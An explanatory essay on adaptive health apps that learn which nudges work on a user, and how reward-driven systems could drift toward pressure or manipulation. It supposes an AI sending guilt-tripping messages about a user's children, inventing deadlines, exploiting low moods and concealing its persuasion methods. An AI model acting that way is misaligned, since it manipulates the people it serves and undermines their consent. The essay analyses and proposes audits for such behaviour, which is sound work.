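# When adaptive assistants learn which nudges work on a resistant user

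## Adaptive health assistants and the people who do not respond

An adaptive assistant is software that changes what it sends a person based on how that person responded before. Health researchers have built such assistants to help people walk more, quit smoking or stay within a gambling budget, usually through a phone and sometimes with a wristband. Most of what the assistants send are nudges, which are prompts or changes in presentation meant to alter behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Some assistants follow rules that their designers wrote in advance. Others learn which messages get a person to act, and the designers steer that learning with a reward, a number the system tries to maximize. Eventually a learning system will have a resistant user, someone who repeatedly does not do what it encourages, for whatever reason. Whether its messages then move from persuasion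 toward pressure or manipulation depends on how its designers built it.

Suppose a walking app can send a suggestion five times a day, and a user has ignored ten of them. The app could send another, change the wording, wait for the evening, send fewer, ask whether she still wants the suggestions, or stop sending them. A friend would want to know why she had not responded, but the app has only a step count. Suppose its reward is the number of steps she takes in the half hour after each decision. If a message adds even a few steps on average, sending it has a higher expected reward than silence every time, however sick of the messages she is, because the reward doesn't count her irritation. For the same reason, a sharper message earns a higher reward than a polite one if it adds more steps.

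Real apps work in a similar way. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) describes HeartSteps, an Android app with a wristband step counter that suggests short walks or breaks from sitting, tailored to the time of day, the weather and the user's location. A user who dislikes a suggestion can press a thumbs-down button, or "snooze" to stop suggestions for 2, 4, 8 or 12 hours, but the woman who ignored ten suggestions pressed neither.

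### The parts of a just-in-time programme

Health researchers call a programme like HeartSteps a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), which uses current data to decide whether, when and how to support a person. In *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions*, Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris (2023) explain the parts of this design using their own app for people who want to gamble less. Three times a day, at partly random times, the app asks users about their cravings, their confidence and what they hope gambling would bring. Each check-in is a decision point, when the system chooses whether to send something and what to send. The app uses the answers to tailor its support, following a decision rule: if they indicate trouble and the person is available, it offers a short exercise drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy.

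An assistant can collect tailoring data without asking the user questions. HeartSteps, for example, gets location and recent steps from the user's devices. Self-report is still more common, though. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed 62 JITAIs, of which over half relied on self-report alone and 13 used only passive monitoring.

An adaptive assistant's options should include sending nothing. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) uses the example of a ten-day trial among people quitting smoking. The trial had three options up to six times a day: no prompt, a prompt for a low-effort coping strategy, or a prompt for a harder one. *A Flexible Micro-Randomized Trial Design and Sample Size Considerations* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a longer menu in DIAMANTE, a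 walking programme for patients with both diabetes and depression. DIAMANTE combines four time windows, five kinds of feedback and four kinds of motivational message, which makes 80 possible combinations a day. The feedback and motivational lists both include "no message", and one kind of feedback adds a positive or negative remark to yesterday's step count.

Designers then need a measure of success, and they generally have two. The long-term, or distal, outcome is the programme's goal, which in HeartSteps is a sustained 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. The short-term, or proximal, outcome is what a single prompt should bring about, such as steps in the next hour. Only the short-term outcome can be measured soon enough for a system to learn much about an individual message, but success on it does not guarantee long-term success. Wolf and colleagues point out that whether someone is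 using a substance six months on often matters more to clinicians than whether they used it the day after a prompt, and that short-term responses may miss habits and delayed effects.

The right time to offer support depends on the person's state. Dowling and colleagues distinguish vulnerability, when a bad outcome is close (during a strong craving, for example), from receptivity, when the person is able and willing to take in support and use it. A related state, opportunity, is when a good change is within reach. These states need not coincide. Someone standing outside a casino may be at their most vulnerable and least inclined to do a breathing exercise.

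### Learning from responses

Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023) noted in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* that designers still wrote most JITAI decision rules by hand. A hand-written rule responds the same way to the hundredth ignored prompt as to the first, unless somebody wrote in an exception. To make the rule itself adapt, designers let an algorithm revise it.

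The second version of HeartSteps learns when to send walking suggestions to people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm. At five decision points each day, it chooses whether to send a suggestion, using the person's location, the temperature, and their steps in the past half hour and the previous day, among other things. Its reward is based on the steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. It uses these records to keep revising its policy, the rule that turns a person's current situation into the probability of sending a suggestion.

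Many health apps that learn use a simpler related method called a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks the action with the best expected immediate reward in the current situation. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits," whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. A contextual bandit does not account for how today's message will affect next week's mood. Liao and colleagues warn that such an algorithm may send too many prompts, because a prompt tends to help immediately and do harm later, as users tire of the prompts.

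Any such learner must choose between exploitation, which means using the action that looks best so far, and exploration, which means trying others to find out whether they are better. HeartSteps does this with Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. For the user who ignored ten suggestions, those failures lower the estimated value of the message that failed but not of a message she has never received. If the system has more messages to choose from, it therefore becomes more likely to send her an untried one.

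### Randomizing the same person hundreds of times

Before an algorithm chooses messages, researchers need to find out whether the messages have any effect. An ordinary randomized trial assigns each person once, to the app or to a comparison group, and compares the groups at the end. It can show that the app as a whole worked, but it is poorly suited to showing whether one part of it, such as a lunchtime suggestion, helped or stopped helping in week four.

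Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomized trial for this purpose. It randomizes each person again at every decision point to measure the short-term effect of a prompt. In their plan for HeartSteps, each suggestion had a 40% chance of being sent. An even split would have given more statistical power, but they chose the lower rate to spare participants some of the annoyance, interruption and effort that prompts cause. With five decisions a day for 42 days, each participant is randomized 210 times. The trial needs relatively few participants because researchers can compare a person's steps after prompted lunchtimes with the same person's steps after unprompted ones. They calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect a small effect, even if people were available only half the time. The trial ran with 44 adults, who chose the five times of day themselves, according to *Efficacy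 of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019).

HeartSteps sends nothing to someone who is driving or already walking, and the estimate of a suggestion's effect covers only the moments when a person could have received one. Klasnja and colleagues noted that the group of people available at those moments changes as a trial goes on. People for whom the app works may already be walking when a decision point arrives, and people whom it annoys may keep pressing snooze, so both drop out of the estimate. A prompt could therefore look steadily effective while people who strongly dislike it are no longer counted. For this reason, they recommend estimating the effect separately over time and also studying who becomes unavailable.

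A micro-randomized trial normally keeps its randomization probabilities fixed, whereas a learning assistant shifts them toward whatever has worked. DIAMANTE compares the two approaches. One group gets messages chosen with equal probability, a second gets messages chosen with probabilities an algorithm learns, and a third is a control.

### Four reasons for the same silence

Lee and Park (2025), in *Understanding Disengagement in AI-based Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions*, treat each response to a prompt as a series of steps: the person has to notice the prompt, be available, and decide to follow through. Habituation, in which responses weaken as the same kind of prompt recurs, makes every step less likely. Their model suggests three reasons for non-response, and reluctance about the goal itself is a fourth.

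The person may be unable to act when the nudge arrives. Phones detect driving well enough, but *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) cautions that raw sensor signals are only loosely related to people's psychological availability, and that someone who is free to act may not be willing to. In a field study of a mental health app, *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025), participants were more willing to do a suggested task while walking or eating, times a designer might have ruled out. Some people also comply late. A participant in *Promoting participation in physical activity through Snacktivity*, a study of very short bouts of exercise, described finishing the potatoes before going out for the walk. A system like HeartSteps records a failure if such a delay lasts more than half an hour.

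People may also fail to respond because they did not notice a message. *Gamified Text Messaging Contingent on Device-Measured Steps* tested text messages with cancer survivors, including some that asked for a reply. Participants answered 73% of one type and 37% of another. In interviews, they said they sometimes did not realise they had missed any. Later texts could bury earlier ones, particularly when a participant had been very active, so some of the missing replies were from people who were exercising as the programme intended.

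Some people stop responding because of fatigue. Lee and Park followed 54 students for eight weeks with an app that sounded an alarm after 50 minutes of sitting and offered about ten US cents for taking 100 steps within ten minutes. The students complied with 53% of alarms in the first week and 22% in the eighth. Lee and Park had admitted only volunteers who said they intended to change, so widespread initial dislike of the goal cannot explain the fall. In interviews, students cited boredom with repetitive prompts, but also badly timed alarms, small rewards and doubts about whether the app counted their movement correctly.

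Finally, the person may not want the goal. She may have installed the app because a doctor or a spouse urged her to, or she may have wanted to walk more in January and changed her mind by March. The trials are least informative about this case, because people who do not want to walk more seldom volunteer for a walking study, and some studies screen them out.

All four cases look the same in the log of a system that records messages and steps. Each shows a suggestion followed by few steps, but they call for different responses. Someone in a meeting needs a prompt at a better moment, someone who missed the buzz may be glad of a louder one, and someone worn out by prompts needs fewer of them. The user who does not want to walk needs to be asked whether to continue and given an easy way to stop. Confusing these cases is risky because an insistent reminder would help the person who missed the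 buzz. A system that learns from her that insistence works may go on to use it when she has noticed the prompt and would rather not walk.

Buttons could distinguish some of these cases, but only for people who press them. Asking directly is more informative but adds another prompt.

### What drift toward pressure requires

Participants in the Snacktivity study described annoyance and guilt over prompts they had not acted on, and one felt that the notifications became more insistent as they were ignored. The app may have repeated itself, or the same notification may have become more irritating by the fifth time. Either way, these participants experienced pressure, which is influence that makes refusal unpleasant, through guilt, urgency or repetition, without removing the option to refuse. Coercion removes that option or attaches a threat to it, and manipulation bypasses a person's judgement.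 A learning algorithm can arrive at pressure without anyone intending it only if four conditions hold together.

1. A pressuring action is available. With only "send" and "do not send" to choose from, HeartSteps can press a user through repetition and in no other way. Other menus have more on them. The trial in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* randomizes a loss-framed reminder at mealtimes against a neutral one and one about consistent logging, partly to lay the ground for future adaptive systems. An assistant that writes its own messages has no fixed menu at all.

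2. It earns more reward than the alternatives, with this user and within the period the system measures. Ten ignored suggestions do not establish that. If nothing moves her, every message scores the same and the algorithm has no reason to prefer a harsh one. If harshness makes her dig in, it scores worse.

3. The system tries it. An algorithm cannot learn the value of a message it never sends. Exploration makes the trying likely, and in HeartSteps it is deliberate: Liao and colleagues keep the probability of each action away from zero whenever the user is available, so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards. On a menu with a guilt-inducing message, the same precaution would guarantee that some users receive it.

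4. Nothing charges for its cost. In the simulated walking app that Karine and colleagues built, a badly tailored message and no message at all bring the same immediate reward, zero extra steps. But the message also raises a hidden risk of quitting, and three in a row are enough to take a new user from no risk to gone. An algorithm that looks only at the next step count cannot tell that message from silence. HeartSteps does impose a charge: it keeps a running tally of recent suggestions and becomes less likely to send another when the expected gain does not cover the estimated loss of later steps. The charge is in steps, however, so guilt that leaves a person's walking unchanged costs the system nothing.

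## Where persuasion becomes pressure, manipulation or coercion

Suppose the woman who ignored ten walking suggestions now gets one of three messages. The first tells her, accurately, that regular walking lowers blood pressure. The second reads: "Your children are counting on you. Don't let them down again today." The third warns that she will lose her health insurance discount unless she reaches 6,000 steps by tonight. If all three add the same number of steps, a system rewarded for steps gets the same reward for each. Most people would not see the messages as equivalent, but philosophers disagree about why, and the answer affects which ones a designer should allow.

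The blood-pressure fact is the easy case. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. Coercion restricts her options until the only rational one is the one the coercer wants. Both are usually done openly.

The discount threat is open too, but whether it is coercive depends on her finances. She can ignore a discount worth the price of a coffee, but if she can't afford her insurance without it, she has little real choice. Insurers do run schemes of this general kind. *Digital health promotion* (Koh, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2021) mentions Vitality, an incentive programme created by the South African company Discovery and used by insurers around the world. A message that threatens a large discount is also not a nudge, because a nudge by definition leaves economic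 incentives mostly unchanged. Who controls the discount matters too, because an app that accurately reports an insurer's rule is informing her, while one that invents the deadline is lying to her.

### Is a guilt trip manipulation?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The guilt message is a poor example of manipulation by that definition, because its purpose is obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert guilt-tripping. Once the user notices the guilt-tripping, she can weigh it like any other influence and decide to stay on the sofa.

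However, an adaptive assistant can hide why it sends a message, even when the user can read every word. Perhaps it sends the guilt message because mentioning her children late in the evening has got her walking three times before. Even the blood-pressure fact looks more like manipulation if the app saved it for the night after her father's stroke. Susser and colleagues give a similar example. They consider a doctor's advertisement with only contact details harmless on a health website, but they would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement aimed at people suspected of being depressed, at the hours when those people probably feel worst.

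Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) surveys competing definitions of manipulation. Noggle objects to defining it as hidden influence, because people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation even though they are hard to miss. Some defenders of the definition reply that the manipulator hides only the intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

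Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this covers hypnosis or subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine), and none of the three messages resembles these. If the definition includes any influence that works other than by giving reasons, then graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation. The guilt message falls somewhere between, since her children do have a stake in her health. In health psychology, Michaelsen and Esch (2022) make a related distinction in *Functional Mechanisms of Health Behavior Change Techniques* between "boosting", which strengthens the resources a person uses to reflect, and nudging, which activates emotional resources and can work without her noticing. They acknowledge that the two-system psychology behind this distinction remains controversial.

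Noggle's own early proposal, from 1996, treated manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should fit the situation. The guilt message fails this test because skipping a walk on a wet Tuesday doesn't let her children down, so guilt doesn't fit. If her doctor had warned her that inactivity was endangering her life, some worry about her children would fit, and the message would be harder to fault. The discount threat passes the test if she could really lose the discount.

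Nagging doesn't have to involve a trick, though, so other philosophers count some kinds of pressure as manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient is neither convinced nor forced. The guilt message and the threat of losing a small discount work in much the same way. Repetition can turn even the blood-pressure fact into pressure, although Noggle doubts that it is manipulative to keep offering sound arguments after being told they are unwelcome.

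In 2025 Noggle suggested that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or emotion, and manipulative pressure gets a person to act against her own better judgement. The woman makes this second kind of mistake if she thinks she should rest a sore knee but walks anyway to make the guilt stop. She doesn't make it if she decides that the discount is worth half an hour's walk. It is not settled whether manipulative pressure always works through this kind of mistake.

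In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk focuses on the sender instead. Klenk grants that the trickery account avoids counterexamples that defeat the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts, but still rejects it. On Klenk's own account, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for that person to do what the manipulator wants.

A learning system fares worst under this definition. A contextual bandit picks both the blood-pressure fact and the guilt message because steps went up afterwards. Its choice doesn't depend on whether the fact gives this particular woman a reason to walk, so even a true message could count as manipulative. That seems too harsh on an app whose designers checked every message, and Klenk's account doesn't have to lead to that conclusion. The algorithm can't take care over users' reasons, but the designers can, by permitting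 only messages that would give a user a real reason. If an assistant writes its own messages, though, the designers have no finished list to check.

No definition has won general agreement. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it matters less to agree on one than to identify the feature of an influence that people object to, and ask whether it is a problem. For adaptive assistants, four terms separate most of those features:

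- **Persuasion** openly gives a person true and relevant reasons.
- **Pressure** makes refusal unpleasant but still possible.
- **Manipulation** gets around her judgement, by hiding how the influence works or by inducing a false belief or an unfitting emotion.
- **Coercion** leaves her no reasonable way to refuse.

Some messages fit two categories. The guilt message is pressure if it hurts her, and it is also manipulation if the guilt is unwarranted or if the app chose the message using a hidden record of what affects her.

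### Can a bandit intend to manipulate?

Most of these accounts assume a human manipulator with intentions. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what could replace those intentions in software whose designers never meant it to manipulate. They describe possible definitions of manipulation using four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

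A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives to influence a person's state of mind by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path from the system's action to its reward runs through that state of mind. In the walking app, one path runs from the guilt message through her guilt to her steps. The incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have too little data to find it. The incentive also depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. A bandit rewarded for the next half hour gains nothing by making her feel guilty for months. But if its designers repeatedly retrain it and keep whichever version produces the highest monthly step count, they may select for months of guilt without noticing.

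Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. This does not account for pressure. The woman who sees the guilt message, resents it and ignores it has not assented, but it would be odd to say that the app coerced her.

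Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. If a guilt message gets a user to walk, which lowers her blood pressure, but also makes her miserable, somebody has to weigh the misery against the health benefit to decide whether the message harmed her.

Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a bandit. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. Under one formal test they cite, a system intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and the action was at least as good as any other according to the system's own model of the world and its own goals. A bandit that sends the guilt message because it has the highest estimated reward seems to pass. But its "model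 of the world" may be little more than an estimate that message 7, sent on a weekday evening, adds 80 steps, and it contains nothing about guilt or children. Another test requires that the system can observe the result and foresee that its action will cause it. The bandit can observe and predict only steps, so under this test the most it can intend is a change in the number of steps.

Exploration complicates this further. The first time Thompson sampling tries the guilt message on her, it has little or no evidence about how she will respond. Carroll and colleagues regard a harmful action taken while exploring as accidental in a sense, and they worry that a definition without intent would still count it as manipulation. By the fiftieth time, when the probability of sending the message has been rising, the action is no longer accidental. A more practical test, adapted from work they cite on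 what makes a system an agent, is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A bandit would send the guilt message less often if it stopped increasing her step count, so it can pass this behavioural test while failing one based on planning. Carroll and colleagues insist that the designers are responsible either way.

### What people accept from a persuasive machine

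Philosophers' verdicts may not match those of ordinary users. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi (2016), in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, tested people's judgements with trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In their version, a stationmaster or an intelligent surveillance system urges a bystander to act, using a plain argument, an appeal to positive or negative emotions, or a lie. Participants judged whether it was morally acceptable to use the message. In one lie, quoted in an earlier paper on the experiment, *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (2014), the bystander is told that the weight of the man pushed onto the tracks would activate an electronic system that stops the trolley.

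In a study of 124 psychology students in northern Italy, participants accepted the argument in 57% of their judgements, the lie in 55%, the appeal to positive emotion in 37% and the appeal to negative emotion in 24%. The researchers had expected argument to do better than lying, and they suggest that a liar seems to take responsibility for the outcome because the bystander has been misled. It made no difference whether the speaker was human or machine. A second study of 237 Americans largely confirmed the pattern. In that study, 81% said persuasion by a machine was morally unacceptable, but this general view did not predict their judgements of particular messages.

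The low score for negative emotion counts somewhat against the guilt message, but the evidence is limited because participants were judging words spoken to someone else in an emergency. Someone who forgives a lie that saves five people may still not want her walking app to lie to her about her insurance.

Stock and colleagues hope that future systems will adapt to each person's moral attitudes as well as to the situation. In their second study, 38% of participants were in a group that was relatively tolerant of lies, and 29% were in one that preferred plain argument. A system that adapted this way might lie more to the tolerant group, even though finding a lie acceptable in a story does not mean agreeing to be lied to.

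### Consent to the goal and consent to the means

The case for nudging people for their own good starts with the fact that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of the nudge, argue that it might as well be the healthy food. The gains can be large. Carroll and colleagues cite organ donation, where registrations rise greatly when people are donors unless they opt out. Nudging also seems easier to justify in a walking app than in a cafeteria, because the user installed the app to walk more. When she is tempted to give up, a push may help her do what she had already decided to do.

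Noggle answers the argument that influence is unavoidable with the example of a crowded subway carriage. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The argument is even weaker for an adaptive assistant, which can usually send nothing. When it does send a message, it has to choose some wording, but it doesn't have to use guilt.

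The appeal to her January decision is harder to answer. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example to save a life, but argue that it always harms people by interfering with how they decide, even when it moves them toward goals they chose themselves. Klenk and Hancock dispute part of this in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They argue that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs to test the claim. If they are right, showing that the app manipulated her does not show that she has lost control over her choices.

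Even a user who still wants the goal may object to the method. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) separates consent to the ends of persuasion from consent to its means. Jacobs would have an app ask for separate consent to the target behaviour, the persuasive techniques, the kinds of contact (such as up to five texts a day) and the use of data. The app must also leave the user's options largely unburdened, tell her that it is trying to influence her and how, and pursue a goal that she shares. Agreeing to walk more and to receive five messages a day would not mean that the woman had agreed to messages about her children.

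This kind of consent is harder to rely on with a learning system than with a fixed programme, because the system settles on its methods after she has signed up. Her goals may also change. Jacobs therefore wants withdrawal to be easy at any time, and gives priority to voluntary use even if easy withdrawal undermines the persistence needed to change a habit. Even with easy withdrawal, stopping may be hard for someone whose employer pays for the app or whose return to work depends on it.

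Research on healthcare nudges has paid much less attention to consent than to autonomy. In *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, Shang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies published between 2013 and 2023. Concerns about autonomy appeared in 22, informed consent and transparency in four, fairness in two, and risk of harm in one. Most of the studies were conceptual, and digital nudges were underrepresented, so finding only one that raised the risk of harm does not show that harm is rare. The counts suggest that this research offers designers little guidance on what to disclose or how to detect harm.

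### A profile that can serve any goal

A persuasion profile records how well each influence strategy, such as an appeal to experts, a reminder of what friends are doing, or guilt, is estimated to work on one person, whereas a music recommender learns which songs someone likes. The same strategies can serve many purposes. If the walking app learns that the woman gives in when a message mentions her children, an insurer could use that record to sell her life insurance, and a political campaign could use it to win her vote. Her consent to the walking goal doesn't cover either use.

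Health data has been used beyond its original purpose before. Koh and colleagues describe how, in 1997, police in Western Australia used blood samples from a newborn screening programme to investigate suspected incest, without the consent of the children or their mothers. The offender was convicted, but the hospital feared that parents would stop having their babies screened, and it eventually destroyed decades of samples.

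Profiling also creates an incentive for a system not to disclose what it is doing. Stock and colleagues report that telling people about the aims and effects of an influence strategy makes it less likely to succeed. If the system is rewarded only for success, disclosing its method will therefore tend to lower its reward.

The people a profile describes best often have the most to lose. Jacobs imagines Miriam, who is 88 and uses a smart pill bottle that can report missed doses to her family. Because she depends on them, she finds it hard to refuse them access, and she fears they will use the reports to move her into a nursing home. The device was supposed to help her live independently, but it makes her feel more powerless. Elisa, a woman in her twenties who exercises compulsively, uses a calorie counter that rewards her with badges for meeting its targets, and a system that learned from her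 responses would rate her as a great success.

### Signs to look for in the message log

An auditor can check for many of these problems if the log records every message, the available alternatives, and the probability of choosing each. The auditor should first look for escalation by plotting, for each user, the probability of messages that use guilt, urgency or threats against the number of prompts in a row that she has ignored. One harsh message may be exploration, but a probability that keeps rising with each ignored prompt suggests that the system has learned to respond to resistance with pressure. The auditor should separately examine the hours after she presses snooze or thumbs-down, because she has then explicitly refused.

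The auditor can also check whether the messages are true by comparing each health claim with the evidence and each deadline with the insurer's actual rules. Another check is what predicts the harsh messages. If they cluster late at night, after reports of low mood, or among a small group of users, the system may be exploiting vulnerability even though nobody told it to. Comparing the strategies used on each person with those she agreed to would reveal cases where she consented to the goal but not the means, and access records would show whether her profile has been used for anything else.

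The auditor can also run the system on simulated users who respond to facts but not to guilt. If the system stops sending guilt messages, it had been sending them because they worked, whatever the auditor concludes about its intent.

The log cannot show whether users understood what was happening to them, so someone has to interview them. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes, so it is safer to ask an open question about why they think they received a message. The interviews should include the users who respond best, because a search for ignored prompts will not find someone like Elisa.

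## How a system learns which message works on one person

A persuasion profile can be very small. The one in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) holds two numbers for each way of wording an email: an estimate of how often that wording works on the user, and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

The system belonged to a commercial fitness programme whose customers carried an activity monitor. The monitor stored their activity data until they plugged it into a computer, and customers who didn't plug it in got no feedback or coaching. The company emailed customers who had stopped uploading, and the system chose the wording.

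It drew on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence: reciprocity, scarcity, authority, commitment, consensus and liking. The principles concern how someone makes a request, whatever the request is, so a profile of which ones work on a person is easy to reuse for other requests.

*Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes explicit user profiles, built from questionnaires, from implicit ones, built from behaviour. Only an implicit profile changes when the user ignores a message. Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, tested an implicit profile on online shoppers and reported higher revenue than from a version that did not adapt.

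### One request in four versions

The software first had to recognise each user. The programme turned every account number into a code that was hard to reverse, so the server choosing the emails could track a person's responses without knowing who she was.

Five researchers then brainstormed several ways to make the same request, used a sorting test to check that each message expressed the intended principle, and kept two each for authority, consensus and scarcity. The chosen message filled a gap in an otherwise identical email, and the neutral version left that gap empty. One authority message read, "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data." A consensus message mentioned the thousands of people who connected at least weekly, and a scarcity message urged the user not to miss out. All of these messages are mild. Eighty people rated how motivating the emails were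 on a seven-point scale, and the averages ranged from 3.46 for neutral to 4.21 for authority.

The software used a tiny image in each email to record when the user opened it. If she uploaded her data within 24 hours of opening the email, the software recorded a success for the strategy used in that email, and otherwise a failure. It updated the profiles once a day.

The system scores only opened emails, so it learns nothing from a user who deletes every reminder unread. If a user was going to upload that evening anyway, the system credits whichever email she happened to open. The profile records how often an upload follows each message, not how much the message helped. To estimate that, the system would also need to know how often she uploads when it sends nothing. HeartSteps, the walking app, can make that comparison because it randomly withholds some messages.

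### Updating the estimate

The obvious way to estimate how well a message works is to divide successes by attempts. After a single ignored email, however, that gives an estimate of zero, which is absurdly confident. Kaptein and van Halteren instead start from a prior guess, μ, and a number M that says how much weight the guess deserves. If the user has received n emails of one kind and k of them succeeded, then:

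new estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

M works like a number of imaginary earlier emails with a success rate of μ. The larger M is, the more real emails it takes to outweigh this initial guess, so when M is large, the estimate barely moves if she ignores one. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model because a beta distribution describes the uncertainty about the success rate and a binomial distribution describes the count of successes.

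If there is enough data from earlier users, μ can be the success rate across all of them, and the formula then pulls each person's estimate toward that average. Kaptein and van Halteren give the example of an authority message that works 70% of the time in general but only 30% of the time on one person. Part of that gap is probably luck, so the best estimate for her is somewhere in between. If she has seen the message 10 times and M is also 10, the estimate is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50%. If she still responds 30% of the time after seeing it 100 times, the estimate falls to about 34%.

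The fitness programme had no earlier data on these emails, so the researchers took the order of the priors from the motivation ratings. They set authority at 0.52, consensus at 0.50, scarcity at 0.47 and neutral at 0.39, each with a variance of 0.1. In this model M equals μ(1 − μ) divided by the variance, minus 1, which comes to about 1.5 for the three persuasive strategies and 1.4 for the neutral one. The priors therefore counted for about as much as one and a half emails. Putting them through the formula gives these estimates for a user who ignores everything:

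| Strategy | Before any email | After ignoring one of this kind | After ignoring four of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| Consensus | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.136 |
| Scarcity | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.128 |
| Neutral | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.100 |

Four ignored authority emails lower the authority estimate from 0.52 to about 0.14, well below the three strategies the user hasn't seen yet, and the system switches. One ignored email is enough to put authority last. Success moves an estimate just as fast. A single upload after a scarcity email raises the scarcity estimate from 0.47 to 0.68, even if the user only uploaded because she was at her desk.

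### Choosing by lottery

A system that always sent the strategy with the highest estimated success rate could get stuck on a weaker one. If the first email used scarcity and happened to work, the system would keep using scarcity until enough failures lowered its estimate, without trying a message that works better.

Thompson sampling, the method introduced earlier for HeartSteps, avoids this by drawing a random number for each strategy before every email. Each number comes from the beta distribution that describes the strategy's likely success rate, and the system uses the strategy with the highest number. If the system has hardly tried a strategy, the distribution is wide and the draws vary a lot, so the strategy gets chosen fairly often even when its estimated success rate is mediocre. As evidence builds up, the draws cluster around the estimate, and the system rarely chooses a poor strategy.

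With the priors above, authority wins the first lottery about 30% of the time, slightly more than the 25% an even split among four strategies would give it. If the user ignored four authority emails and received nothing else, authority's chance of winning the next lottery would drop to about 3%. She would be unlikely to get four in a row, though, because the lottery shifts towards the other strategies after the first ignored email.

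### Nothing in the ranking says stop

If she ignores each of the four strategies four times, the estimates all drop sharply, to the values in the last column of the table, but authority still ranks first. The lottery compares the emails only with one another, so it always selects one. The system would still send its best message even if it had learned that the message works on her only one time in a thousand.

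Her resistance does make an untried message look better by comparison. If the designers had included a fifth email, saying she was letting her coach down, and had given it a pessimistic prior of 0.30, it would have ranked last at the start. After the sixteen ignored emails it would rank first, with an estimate more than twice the next highest. It would have risen only because the milder messages failed, since the system would have no evidence that guilt works on her or anybody else.

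In the real programme, a human-written rule prevented long runs of failed reminders. Users got a reminder after three days without an upload and another after six. If both failed, the emails stopped until the user uploaded again, which reset the count. The algorithm could not have learned this rule from users' responses, because sending no email was not one of its options.

Adding the option to send nothing would not be enough unless the designers also penalised the system for each email it sent. A reward that counts only uploads favours sending any email that adds even a few.

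### The trial

Kaptein and van Halteren tested the system on new customers during the first half of 2011. They randomly assigned each customer to one of four groups when she first uploaded data. The control group got the neutral email every time. The "best pretested" group got one of the two authority messages, since authority had scored highest with the 80 raters. A third group got messages with randomly picked strategies, and the fourth got messages chosen by the adaptive system. The analysis covered 1,129 users, who received about nine reminders each.

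| Group | Reminders followed by an upload | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Control (neutral email) | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Best pretested (authority) | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain email had a slightly higher raw success rate than the adaptive system. The standard errors were around 1.6 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and the overall differences among the groups were not significant.

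The evidence for the adaptive system comes from changes over time. Reminders generally became less effective the longer people used the service and the more reminders they had received. In a statistical model of individual responses, this decline was slower for the adaptive group than for the control and best-pretested groups. The model estimated that after ten reminders, the odds of success with the control email had fallen about a third further than the odds with an adaptive one. The adaptive group's decline was not significantly slower than that of the group sent random messages (p = 0.13). The model also assumed that all four groups started from the same success rate and differed only in how quickly it fell, so the adaptive system's advantage depends partly on that assumption.

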